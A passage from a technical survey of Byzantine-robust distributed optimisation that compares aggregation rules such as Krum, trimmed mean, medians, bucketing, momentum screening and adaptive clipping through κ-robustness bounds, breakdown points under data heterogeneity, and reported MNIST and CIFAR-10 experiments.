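By 2021 many robust rules had convergence proofs, but nobody could use the proofs to rank the rules. The proofs relied on different assumptions about honest gradients, so a smaller error bound could reflect a better rule or merely a stronger assumption. Blanchard and colleagues assumed noise that vanishes at every stationary point. The theorem for trimmed mean required thin tails, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues assumed that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one.

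Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, kept only the two assumptions that ordinary SGD needs, smoothness and bounded variance. Everything else became a property of the aggregation rule. They call a rule $A$ resilient averaging with coefficient $\lambda$ if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-b$ of them,

$$\lVert A(v_1,\ldots,v_n) - \bar v_S\rVert \le \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert,$$

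where $\bar v_S$ is the average over $S$. The condition covers every such set because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. It involves no probability, so one can check it for a rule once and for all, without knowing anything about the training run.

With worker momentum, the stationarity error then goes to zero for Krum, trimmed mean, both medians and two other rules, as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. The rate is of order

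$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T\left(\frac{1}{n-b}+\lambda^2(n-b)\right)}.$$

The factor $n-b$ appears in the second term because $\lambda$ is defined relative to the largest distance between two honest vectors. If we know only the variance, the expected square of that distance can grow in proportion to the number of workers. For Krum with one Byzantine worker among 100, $\lambda^2(n-b)$ is about 400. A server that could pick one honest worker at random would have a squared error of about $\sigma^2$, which corresponds to a value near 1.

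Farhadkhani and colleagues also made 7,560 training runs on three image datasets. With 5 of 15 or 5 of 25 workers Byzantine, resilient rules with momentum $\beta = 0.99$ came close to attack-free accuracy under all four attacks, but without momentum some attacks severely reduced accuracy. Centred clipping, which they treat as outside their definition, was less consistent. On CIFAR-10, $\beta = 0.99$ protected it against the A Little Is Enough attack but made it perform much worse under the wrong-label attack.

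### κ-robustness

In 2023 Allouah and colleagues replaced the largest distance with the average spread. A rule is κ-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-b$ of them,

$$\lVert A(v_1,\ldots,v_n) - \bar v_S\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-b}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert v_i-\bar v_S\rVert^2.$$

One unusual honest vector now has little effect on the right-hand side when there are many workers, and the factor $n-b$ disappears from the convergence rate.

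No rule can have $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$. For example, suppose up to 4 of 17 workers may be Byzantine, and 13 workers send 0 while the other 4 send 1. If the 13 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0. But the honest workers could also be the four that sent 1 and nine of those that sent 0. Their mean is then $4/13$, and its squared distance from the output is $16/169$. Their average squared spread is $36/169$, so $\kappa$ must be at least $16/36 = 4/9$, which is $b/(n-2b)$.

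Allouah and colleagues omit numerical constants when they list $\kappa$ for four rules, and give the full values in an appendix. Their version of Krum discards $b$ vectors for each candidate instead of $b+1$, which lets it tolerate any $b$ below $n/2$.

| Rule | $\kappa$ without constants | Value for $n=17$, $b=4$ | Proved $\kappa$, same case | Proved $\kappa$ for $n=100$, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
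| Trimmed mean | $\frac{b}{n-2b}\left(1+\frac{b}{n-2b}\right)$ | 0.64 | 3.85 | 0.062 |
| Krum | $1+\frac{b}{n-2b}$ | 1.44 | 8.67 | 6.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\left(1+\frac{b}{n-2b}\right)^2$ | 2.09 | 8.35 | 4.08 |
| Geometric median | $\left(1+\frac{b}{n-2b}\right)^2$ | 2.09 | 8.35 | 4.08 |
| Limit for any rule | $\frac{b}{n-2b}$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.010 |

Of the four, only trimmed mean has a $\kappa$ that shrinks with the share of Byzantine workers. For example, if eight honest workers send $-1$, eight more send $+1$ and one Byzantine worker also sends $+1$, then Krum and both medians output $+1$. The honest mean is 0 and the honest workers' average squared distance from it is 1, so $\kappa$ is at least 1 for these three rules. The lower bound for any rule with one Byzantine worker in 17 is only $1/15$.

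These constants are much smaller than those for centred clipping. In the earlier example, where five of the 25 workers are Byzantine, the proved constants give a slowdown factor of about 34 for trimmed mean and 20,001 for centred clipping. The proof for trimmed mean also covers a Byzantine share of one fifth, which the proof for centred clipping does not.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Krum and the medians lose accuracy because they do little or no averaging. Allouah and colleagues therefore add an averaging step before the rule:

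1. For each received vector $v_i$, find the $n-b$ vectors nearest to it, including $v_i$ itself.
2. Replace $v_i$ by their average.
3. Apply Krum, a median or another rule to the $n$ averages.

In the seven-worker example from the section on the first rules, the six vectors nearest to any honest vector, counting itself, are the six honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest vector with the honest mean, $(3,2)$. The Byzantine vector becomes $(-4.67,-2.67)$, and all four rules in the table then output $(3,2)$. This is an easy case for the method, because a forged vector hidden inside the honest cluster would be included in the averages.

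The damage from such a vector is still limited. An honest worker's $n-b$ nearest neighbours include at least $n-2b$ honest vectors, so at most $b$ Byzantine vectors have taken the place of honest ones. The intruders must also be close to $v_i$, or honest vectors would have ranked ahead of them. From this it follows that the honest workers' mixed vectors lie within an average squared distance of $8b/(n-b)$ times the original spread from the honest mean. If the rule alone has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has

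$$\kappa' \le \frac{8b}{n-b}(\kappa+1).$$

For any rule with constant $\kappa$, $\kappa'$ is of order $b/n$, the same order as the limit. With one Byzantine worker in 100, the bound falls from 6.06 to 0.57 for Krum and from 4.08 to 0.41 for the medians. The extra step takes order $n^2d$ operations, about as many as Krum.

With 4 Byzantine workers in 17, however, the factor $8b/(n-b)$ is 2.5, and mixing worsens the bound for every rule. Krum's rises from 8.67 to 23.8. By this bound, mixing helps Krum only when fewer than about 10% of the workers are Byzantine. Yet it helped a great deal in MNIST experiments with 4 Byzantine workers in 17 and very different data on each worker. The figures below show each method's accuracy under the attack, out of five, that harmed it most. Training without Byzantine workers reached 98.0%.

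| Rule | Lowest accuracy, rule alone | Lowest accuracy with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |

Mixing raised trimmed mean's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, although trimmed mean's $\kappa$ already has the best possible order. A worst-case coefficient evidently misses much of what happens in these runs, and Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might capture it. Mixing sometimes lowers accuracy, as it did for the geometric median under the A Little Is Enough attack, from 92.0% to 81.3%.

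### From κ to a convergence rate

Suppose all honest workers draw from the same data distribution, and let $e_t$ be the difference between the rule's output and the true gradient at $x^t$. With step size $1/L$, the cross terms between gradient and error cancel in the smoothness inequality, and adding up $T$ steps gives the general bound that Xie and colleagues stated in 2018:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla f(x^t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2L\Delta}{T} + \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\lVert e_t\rVert^2.$$

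Here $\Delta$ is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and $\kappa$ now gives a value for the error. If honest workers could compute exact gradients, their vectors would be identical, so the error would be zero and no floor would remain for any finite $\kappa$. The server could then choose the model at which the aggregate had the smallest norm, and the squared gradient norm there would be at most $4L\Delta/T$.

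With minibatches, the rule's output differs from the honest average by an expected squared distance of at most $\kappa\sigma^2$, and the honest average differs from the true gradient by at most $\sigma^2/(n-b)$. Since $\lVert u+v\rVert^2\le2\lVert u\rVert^2+2\lVert v\rVert^2$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla f(x^t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2L\Delta}{T} + 2\kappa\sigma^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n-b}.$$

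Smaller steps can remove the last term, which comes from noise in the honest workers' gradients, but not the term with $\kappa$. Ruan and colleagues separate the two kinds of error in a more careful calculation, where the floor approaches $\kappa\sigma^2$ as the step size shrinks. For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and $\sigma=10$, this floor is 385 for trimmed mean and 867 for Krum, using the proved values of $\kappa$. With $L=\Delta=1$, the attack-free bound after 10,000 steps is 0.07.

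Worker momentum removes this floor by shrinking the spread that $\kappa$ multiplies. For identical data, the main term in the theorem by Allouah and colleagues simplifies to

$$102\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}\left(6\kappa+\frac{1}{n-b}\right)}.$$

If $\kappa$ is of order $b/n$, this rate has the same order as the 2021 rate for momentum with centred clipping, but it holds for a whole class of rules. A rule with constant $\kappa$, such as Krum, also converges, but adding workers does not speed it up.

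The bound is still too loose for planning a training run. For trimmed mean in the example above, it is 49 after 10,000 steps, which is better than a floor of 385 but about 700 times the attack-free figure. The theorem also requires $\beta\approx0.9996$, a memory of about 2,300 rounds, whereas the experiments used $\beta=0.9$. When workers hold different data, there is a further floor of order $\kappa G^2$ that momentum does not remove.

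### MultiKrum and the smallest valid κ

A rule that is κ-robust with $\kappa=4$ is also κ-robust with $\kappa=9$, so a proved value may reflect a loose proof more than a weak rule. In February 2026 Bareilles and colleagues proposed comparing rules by the smallest valid value,

$$\kappa^\star(A) = \sup\ \frac{\lVert A(v_1,\ldots,v_n)-\bar v_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert v_i-\bar v_S\rVert^2},$$

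where the supremum runs over all vectors and all sets $S$ of size $n-b$. They call it an optimal notion of robustness rather than the only one, since closeness to the honest average is not the only property one might want. The convergence theorems hold unchanged with $\kappa^\star$ in place of $\kappa$.

They then bounded $\kappa^\star$ for MultiKrum, the variant that averages the $m$ vectors with the best Krum scores. The upper bound is smallest for $m=n-b$, the largest value they consider.

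| | $n=17$, $b=4$ | $n=100$, $b=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.60 to 8.42 | 1.20 to 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, $m=n-b$ | 1.78 to 5.35 | 0.50 to 2.62 |

Krum's upper bound has barely improved since 2023, when the factor in front of $(n-b)/(n-2b)$ was 6 instead of 5.83. The lower bounds are more informative because they come from explicit sets of vectors on which the rule does badly. MultiKrum's upper bound is clearly lower than Krum's, but the two rules' ranges from lower to upper bound overlap, so the bounds don't prove that averaging several selected vectors is better than choosing one. As the Byzantine share goes to zero, MultiKrum's upper bound tends to 1, while its lower bound, $4b/(n-2b)$, tends to zero.

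A small change to the proof closes much of this gap. It treats the selected honest vectors as if their deviations from the honest mean could all point the same way. But the deviations of all honest vectors add up to zero, so those of the selected ones must equal minus those of the honest vectors left out, and with $m=n-b$ there are at most $b$ of these. Bounding the shorter sum instead gives

$$\kappa^\star \le \frac{b}{n-b}\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{2(n-b)}+\sqrt b}{\sqrt{n-2b}}\right)^2,$$

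which is of order $b/n$, like trimmed mean. For 100 workers with 10 Byzantine it equals 0.90. That is below Krum's lower bound of 1.20, so in this case MultiKrum is provably more robust.

Bareilles and colleagues leave $\kappa^\star$ open for trimmed mean and the two medians, but it can be computed directly for the coordinate-wise median when the number of workers is odd. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, at least nine values in each coordinate are at or above the median, and at least five of those are honest. If the median exceeds the honest mean by $r$, these five values exceed it by at least $r$, so the average squared deviation of the 13 honest values from their mean is at least $5r^2/8$. The median's squared error is therefore at most $8/5$ of that average, and the same bound holds if the median is too low. The bound is reached exactly when eight honest values are 0 and the other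 five honest values and all four Byzantine values are 1. So $\kappa^\star=1.6$ in this case, about a fifth of the proved value of 8.35, and the general formula for odd $n$ with $b$ Byzantine workers is $(n-1)/(n-2b+1)$. The ranking in the 2023 table, which puts the medians at or near the bottom, is therefore little help in choosing a rule.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Whoever runs the server has to choose in advance the number $b$ of Byzantine workers to prepare for, and $\kappa$ depends on $b$ even if every worker is honest. With $b=4$, the guarantee is the same whether four workers attack or none do.

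The actual loss of efficiency is usually smaller. If the noise from honest workers is normally distributed, the coordinate-wise median of a large group has about 57% more variance than the average. Skewed noise is more harmful, as the 2021 runs on imbalanced MNIST showed.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* compared averaging with an approximate geometric median on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, averaging reached 88.7% accuracy and the median 88.1%, a difference within the variation across each method's six runs. In another test, the attacker could try four forged messages against the median and choose among them, with the same selection rule used against both methods. Accuracy fell to 10.0% with averaging and 36.5% with the median. Under milder attacks, however, averaging matched or beat the median.

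### Normalised steps and heavy-tailed noise

All the rates so far assume that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. That fails even for $f(x)=x^4$, whose curvature grows without limit. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, allow the limit to rise with the gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_i(y)\rVert \le \left(L_0+L_1\sup_{u\in[x,y]}\lVert\nabla f_i(u)\rVert\right)\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

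Here $[x,y]$ is the line segment between the two points. A step proportional to the gradient can now overshoot badly where the loss is steep. Their method, Byz-NSGDM, applies a robust rule to the workers' momentum as before, but divides the result $a^t$ by its length:

$$x^t=x^{t-1}-\gamma\frac{a^t}{\lVert a^t\rVert}.$$

Every step then has length $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ of order $T^{-3/4}$ and $1-\beta$ of order $T^{-1/2}$, the smallest expected gradient norm during the run is at most of order

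$$T^{-1/4}+4\kappa_1G.$$

Apart from the floor, the squared gradient norm shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, as in the standard theory, but the theorem guarantees this bound only for at least one point in the run, not for the average over the run. With identical data there is no floor.

The coefficient $\kappa_1$ differs from the $\kappa$ above because Bolatov and colleagues compare distances instead of squared distances. In the example with thirteen zeros and four ones, the output is 0.31 from the second honest mean and the honest values are on average 0.43 from it, so $\kappa_1$ is at least 0.72. In general, $\kappa_1$ is at least $(n-b)/(2(n-2b))$, which exceeds one half whenever any worker is Byzantine. The guaranteed floor is then never below $2G$, whereas $\kappa G^2$ in the standard theory shrinks as the Byzantine share falls.

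The main test used 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, to train a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 1,500 steps, with the digits sorted so that each worker had only a few classes. Other tests used an artificial fourth-power loss and a small character-level language model. In these tests, normalisation made training more robust than momentum alone did.

Normalised steps may also help with heavy-tailed noise, whose variance can be infinite. Bolatov and colleagues outline how to replace the variance bound with a bound on the $p$-th power of the noise, for some $p$ between 1 and 2. They identify the lemma that would need to change but do not derive the resulting rate.

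### Byzantine-robust Muon

Muon, a recent optimizer used to train language models, treats each weight matrix as a matrix instead of a long list of numbers. If the momentum for one matrix has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon steps along $-UV^\top$, which has the same strength in every direction where the momentum is nonzero. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition.

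*Byzantine-Robust Muon*, from November 2026, has each worker send its momentum, applies a robust rule and orthogonalises the aggregate. Its theorem measures the gradient in the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. With the same schedule for step size and momentum as Byz-NSGDM, the average gradient norm shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ towards a floor of

$$\frac{4c\delta G}{1-4c\delta B},$$

where $G$ and $B$ now bound the average nuclear-norm distance between honest gradients and their mean, and $c\delta$ is the coefficient of the rule. The floor vanishes if $G=0$. The formula suggests that it also shrinks with the Byzantine fraction $\delta$, but in the worst case $c\delta$ is at least one half, for the same reason as $\kappa_1$. The proof requires $4c\delta B<1$, so in that case $B$ must be below one half.

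The image tests used a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and a small vision transformer with 5 million, both trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. The data differed greatly between workers, and 5 of the 25 workers were Byzantine. Another test used a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Under an attack that adapts to the defence, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy on the ResNet, compared with 41.3% for the next best method, which uses only the sign of each coordinate. But Muon's accuracy on the worst class fell to 25.1%, from 72.4% without an attack.

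Much of this lead comes from faster training. After 500 rounds without an attack, Muon had reached 88.6% accuracy, while a version that only normalised each weight matrix had reached 50.8%. A further experiment separated speed from robustness by running both methods for 200 more rounds from the same trained model. Without an attack, their accuracies differed by 0.6 percentage points. Reversed gradients at five times the usual strength lowered Muon's accuracy by 1.9 points less than the other method's. Another attack lowered it by 0.8 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Orthogonalisation itself therefore adds at most a little robustness, and the protection comes mainly from the aggregation rule and the workers' momentum.

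## Unlike data across workers and the error it makes unavoidable

Worker momentum works because an honest worker's noise changes from round to round and averages out, but it does not remove differences between the workers' data. If five hospitals train a model together and one of them treats only children, its gradients differ from the others' in much the same way every round. Averaging over time only makes this difference clearer, and the server receives a constant bias, as it would from an attacker.

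*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the dilemma that arises when workers hold different data. The server should ignore an odd update from a malicious worker, but an odd update from an honest worker may carry information that no other worker can supply. The server cannot tell the two cases apart from the updates alone.

Robust rules can lose accuracy when workers hold unlike data, even when nobody attacks. In one test, 20 honest workers trained on a version of MNIST with digit classes of very unequal size. Krum and both medians reached about 98% accuracy when the data was shuffled among the workers, but only 80% to 90% when it was divided by class, while plain averaging stayed near 99%. Larger minibatches, which helped in the similar 2021 experiment, don't help here, because a larger sample of one worker's data is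 no more similar to the other workers' data.

An attacker can exploit this using only genuine gradients. In the mimic attack, all Byzantine workers copy the vector of one chosen honest worker. With 5 of 25 workers Byzantine and the data divided by class, the attack reduced Krum's accuracy to 37%, compared with 90% on shuffled data. Plain averaging still reached 93%, because the copies only give one honest worker's vector a weight of 6/25 in the average.

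### Measuring how far workers differ

Any guarantee needs a limit on how far honest workers may disagree. The usual one is $(G,B)$ heterogeneity, which requires that at every $x$

$$\frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_H(x)\rVert^2 \le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla f_H(x)\rVert^2.$$

$G$ limits how much the workers' gradients can differ at a stationary point of the average loss, where the last term is zero. A larger $B$ allows them to differ more where the average gradient is large.

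Earlier analyses mostly set $B=0$. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this excludes even least-squares regression. In its example, a model with one parameter $x$ predicts $x$ times the input. Worker 1 holds one data point with input 1 and target 0, and worker 2 holds one with input 0 and target 1. Their gradients are $x$ and 0, with mean $x/2$, so the average squared difference from the mean is $x^2/4$. With $B=0$, no constant $G^2$ can bound this for every $x$. But $x^2/4$ is also the squared norm of the mean gradient, so $G=0$ and $B=1$ fit exactly.

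$G=0$ also describes overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. The honest workers' gradients are then all zero at the same point, even if they differ everywhere else.

For convex local losses, the condition holds if $G^2$ is twice the average squared norm of the honest gradients at the minimum and $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$. $L_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant among honest workers, and $\mu$ is the curvature of the average loss.

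### Two possible worlds

A small example shows that unlike data makes some error unavoidable. Ten workers, two of them Byzantine, train a one-parameter model. Eight workers report gradients of $x^2/2$, which is minimized at 0, and two report gradients of $(x-a)^2/2$, which is minimized at $a$. The gradients are noiseless, and each worker reports gradients of the same function throughout.

- **World 1:** the two workers with minimum at $a$ are Byzantine. The honest loss has gradient $x$, and the right answer is 0.
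- **World 2:** two of the eight workers with minimum at 0 are Byzantine. Six honest workers have their minimum at 0 and two at $a$, so the honest gradient is $x-a/4$, and the right answer is $a/4$.

The server receives the same messages in both worlds. Whatever $x$ it returns, the squared gradient is $x^2$ in world 1 and $(x-a/4)^2$ in world 2. The larger of the two is smallest at $x=a/8$, where both equal $a^2/64$.

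In world 2, a quarter of the honest workers differ from the rest by $a$, so the average squared difference from the honest mean is

$$G^2=\frac14\cdot\frac34\,a^2=\frac{3a^2}{16}.$$

In terms of $G$, the unavoidable error $a^2/64$ is $G^2/12$. Since $b/(n-2b)=2/6$, this equals

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{b}{n-2b}\,G^2.$$

Neither extra rounds nor a record of which machine sent each value helps. Such a record would have been enough in the earlier two-run example with noisy gradients, but here the same two machines send the unusual values in both scenarios.

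### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues extend the argument to workers whose losses also differ in curvature. They prove that no method can guarantee any finite error unless

$$\frac bn<\frac1{2+B^2},$$

and that below this breakdown point the worst-case squared gradient norm is at least

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}\,G^2.$$

For 100 workers, this gives the following limits.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine workers | Least error with $b=10$ | Least error with $b=19$ |
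|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | $0.031\,G^2$ | $0.077\,G^2$ |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | $0.036\,G^2$ | $0.11\,G^2$ |
| 3 | 1/5 | 19 | $0.050\,G^2$ | $0.95\,G^2$ |

A variation on the ten-worker example shows why the breakdown point falls. Suppose six workers have flat losses and always report a gradient of zero. Two others report gradients of the loss $x^2/2$, and the last two report gradients of the loss $(x-z)^2/2$. Either pair could be Byzantine. Although eight of the ten workers are honest, the flat losses don't distinguish between 0 and $z$, which leaves two workers' reports supporting each. For any $x$, the squared honest gradient is at least $z^2/64$ in one of the two cases, and $z$ can be arbitrarily large.

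The honest workers in this example satisfy the heterogeneity condition with $G=0$ and $B^2=3$, so the breakdown point is exactly two Byzantine workers in ten. Having $G=0$, as an overparameterised model does, therefore gives no protection once the Byzantine share reaches the breakdown point.

The general formula for convex losses can give a very low breakdown point. For example, if $L_{\max}/\mu=100$, then $B^2=199$ and the breakdown point is one Byzantine worker in 201. This value of $B^2$ always suffices, but a particular problem may satisfy the condition with a much smaller one.

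### How close gradient descent comes to the limit

A matching upper bound follows from the inequality used for every rule so far. If workers send exact gradients and the server's rule is κ-robust, the squared error of the aggregate is at most $\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\lVert\nabla f_H(x)\rVert^2$. With step size $1/L$, smoothness then gives

$$f_H(x^{t+1})\le f_H(x^t)-\frac{1-\kappa B^2}{2L}\lVert\nabla f_H(x^t)\rVert^2+\frac{\kappa G^2}{2L}.$$

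Adding this up over $T$ steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla f_H(x^t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2L\Delta}{(1-\kappa B^2)T}+\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. The $G$ part of the disagreement leaves a floor. The $B$ part slows progress by the factor $1-\kappa B^2$ and also raises the floor, and if $\kappa B^2\ge1$ the proof gives nothing.

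The smallest $\kappa$ that any rule could have is $b/(n-2b)$, which gives a floor of $bG^2/(n-(2+B^2)b)$, four times the lower bound. But nobody has found a rule with that $\kappa$. For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the impossibility result allows any $B^2$ below 2.25, whereas the proved $\kappa$ of 3.85 for trimmed mean covers only $B^2$ below 0.26. Nearest-neighbour mixing achieves the best order of error, but its breakdown point is also below the theoretical limit.

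In experiments, robust training also fails well before half the workers are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of only one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sending reversed gradients. Krum, trimmed mean and both medians, all with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$. A method they did not test might have tolerated more Byzantine workers, so the experiment doesn't measure the breakdown point.

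### Bucketing

The remedies that follow either bring a rule's error down to the general limit or add an assumption that rules out the worst cases. Bucketing, the 2020 proposal by Karimireddy and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Shuffle the $n$ received vectors at random and divide them into buckets of $s$.
2. Average the vectors in each bucket.
3. Apply Krum, a median or another rule to the bucket averages.

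Suppose 21 honest workers hold different data, and 11 of them always send $+1$ while 10 always send $-1$. The mean is about 0.05, but the median is $+1$ in every round, just as it would be without the other ten workers. With buckets of two, most buckets contain one of each value and average to 0, so the median of the bucket averages is almost always 0.

Averaging in buckets of $s$ workers reduces the expected squared distance between two honest buckets by a factor of $s$, but one Byzantine worker corrupts its whole bucket. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which up to 5 are bad. Buckets of three give only 9 averages, so the bad ones could be a majority. Bucketing therefore improves accuracy but tolerates fewer Byzantine workers.

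The table gives accuracy on MNIST with the data divided by class, for the two tests at the start of this section. Each bucket holds two vectors.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
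| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping hardly needed this change, since it already uses every worker's vector. Its drawback is that the clipping radius depends, in theory, on how much honest workers differ. The experiments set the radius with a fixed formula, $10/(1-\beta)$.

With suitable bucket sizes, the squared error of Krum and the geometric median falls to order $\delta$ times the honest spread. With worker momentum and $B=0$, this gives an error floor of order $\delta G^2$, which matches a lower bound in the same paper. Nearest-neighbour mixing later reached the same order without random shuffling, so its guarantee holds for any set of vectors, not just on average over the shuffles.

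For overparameterised models, where $G=0$, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error floor disappears and training converges at the same rate as with identical data. The honest gradients become more alike as training proceeds, which makes it harder for attackers to disguise harmful gradients as honest ones. The proof requires $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is the constant in the rule's error bound. For $c=1$ and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, $B^2$ must be below 0.17, although the general breakdown point would allow any value below 8.

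### Limiting every worker's difference

The floor of order $\delta G^2$ is optimal if we know only the average difference between honest workers. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, obtain a smaller one by limiting the difference of each worker:

$$\max_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_H(x)\rVert^2\le\zeta^2 \quad\text{for all } x.$$

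Momentum Screening keeps a worker's momentum vector only if at least half of all vectors lie within distance $\tau$ of it, then averages the vectors it keeps. The server sets $\tau$ large enough for every honest vector to pass. Any Byzantine vector that passes must be within $\tau$ of at least one honest vector, because fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. The Byzantine workers can therefore shift the average by at most $2\delta\tau$.

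Momentum removes most of the noise, so $\tau$ eventually has to cover only differences of order $\zeta$, and the error floor is of order $\delta^2\zeta^2$. Murata and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order under their assumption. They also assume bounded gradients and noise with thin tails.

Ignoring constants, $\delta^2\zeta^2$ is smaller than $\delta G^2$ when $\delta<G^2/\zeta^2$. In world 2 of the first ten-worker example, the two odd workers' gradients are $3a/4$ from the honest mean. This makes $\zeta^2$ three times $G^2$, so screening has the smaller floor if less than a third of the workers are Byzantine. But if only one of 1,000 honest workers has odd data, $\zeta^2$ is 999 times $G^2$, and screening has the smaller floor only if the Byzantine share is below about 0.1%. The added assumption is therefore much more useful when many workers differ moderately than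 when a few differ greatly.

Murata and colleagues measured $\zeta/G$ between roughly 1 and 3 on several neural networks. They then trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with 3 of 20 workers Byzantine. Half of the training data was shuffled among the honest workers and half was sorted by class. Under the worst of five attacks for each method, screening reached 82.8% accuracy. Krum with bucketing came next with 40.6%, and centred clipping reached 22.7%.

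The comparison somewhat favours screening, because the final value of $\tau$ was chosen for each model and dataset and none of the five attacks was designed to pass the screening test. The server needs a good estimate of $\zeta$, though it doesn't need to know the number of Byzantine workers. The method also requires a message for every model update, since several local steps between messages could make honest workers drift further apart.

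### Adaptive clipping and learned weights

Many successful experiments had clipped gradients, shortening any that exceeded a fixed limit, before applying a robust rule, although no theory supported this. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that clipping with a fixed limit destroys κ-robustness. If all honest workers send the same vector, a κ-robust rule must return it exactly, but clipping shortens the vector if it is longer than the limit.

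They propose adaptive robust clipping (ARC) in place of a fixed limit. The server sorts the vectors by length, takes the longest $k=\lfloor 2b(n-b)/n\rfloor$, and shortens them to the length of the next longest. In the seven-worker example from the first rules, $k=1$, and the server shortens the forged vector $(-39,-26)$ to about $(-6.1,-4.0)$, which has the same length as the longest honest vector, $(7,2)$. Since $k$ is never smaller than $b$, no vector that reaches the aggregation rule is longer than the longest honest one.

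ARC raises a rule's $\kappa$ by at most $2b/(n-2b)$, which can make the guarantee up to three times weaker. But if the honest gradients are bounded at the initial model, ARC can achieve an error below the general lower bound. The tie between two pairs of workers shows how this is possible. If training starts at $x=0$, the pair with its minimum at $z$ starts with gradients of length $z$, so limiting the honest gradients at the start also limits $z$, whereas the general lower bound places no limit on it.

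In experiments on MNIST with ten honest workers whose data differed extremely, ARC helped most when the number of Byzantine workers was close to the breakdown point. A fixed clipping length protected against reversed gradients but failed completely against wrong labels, while ARC handled both attacks.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani et al., 2026) lets the server learn how much weight to give each worker. Its method, FedLAW, minimises $\sum_i w_if_i(x)$ over both the model and the weights, with a cap on each weight and on the number of workers with nonzero weight. In each round the server sends out a trial update, and the workers return their losses and gradients at that point. A worker's weight rises if its gradient agrees with the weighted average and falls if it reports a high loss. This takes two exchanges per model update instead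 of one.

Unequal weights can correct an imbalance in the data that remain after the server excludes some workers. But minimising over the weights also favours workers whose data are easy to fit, so an honest worker with harder data may lose influence.

The theorem assumes that honest workers have similar losses and that no Byzantine vector is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping. The guarantee is still weak, because with 2 Byzantine workers out of 10, and with the average squared difference $H^2$ between honest workers' expected gradients as the only source of error, the proved bound on the squared bias is $18H^2$. In a test on MNIST with 40% of the workers sending reversed gradients, the method did much better than this bound suggests and kept the malicious workers' weights low.

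### Trusted data at the server

A server with its own clean data can check the workers' messages against those data. How much this helps depends on what the data represent. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that earlier methods overcome the problem when the server has the entire training set, as in cluster training or volunteer computing. The owner of a cluster can also shuffle the data before distributing them, which makes $G$ small from the start.

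Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, study a server that has only a small dataset, or one client it trusts. Let $\hat f$ be the loss on the trusted data and $a$ the robust aggregate at the current model $x$. The server computes the next model by approximately minimising

$$\hat f(y)+\langle a-\nabla\hat f(x),\,y\rangle+\frac1{2\eta}\lVert y-x\rVert^2$$

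over $y$, where $\eta$ plays the role of a step size. The middle term corrects the slope of the trusted loss to agree with the workers' estimate, and the last keeps the new model near the old one. The server can do all this work without contacting the workers again.

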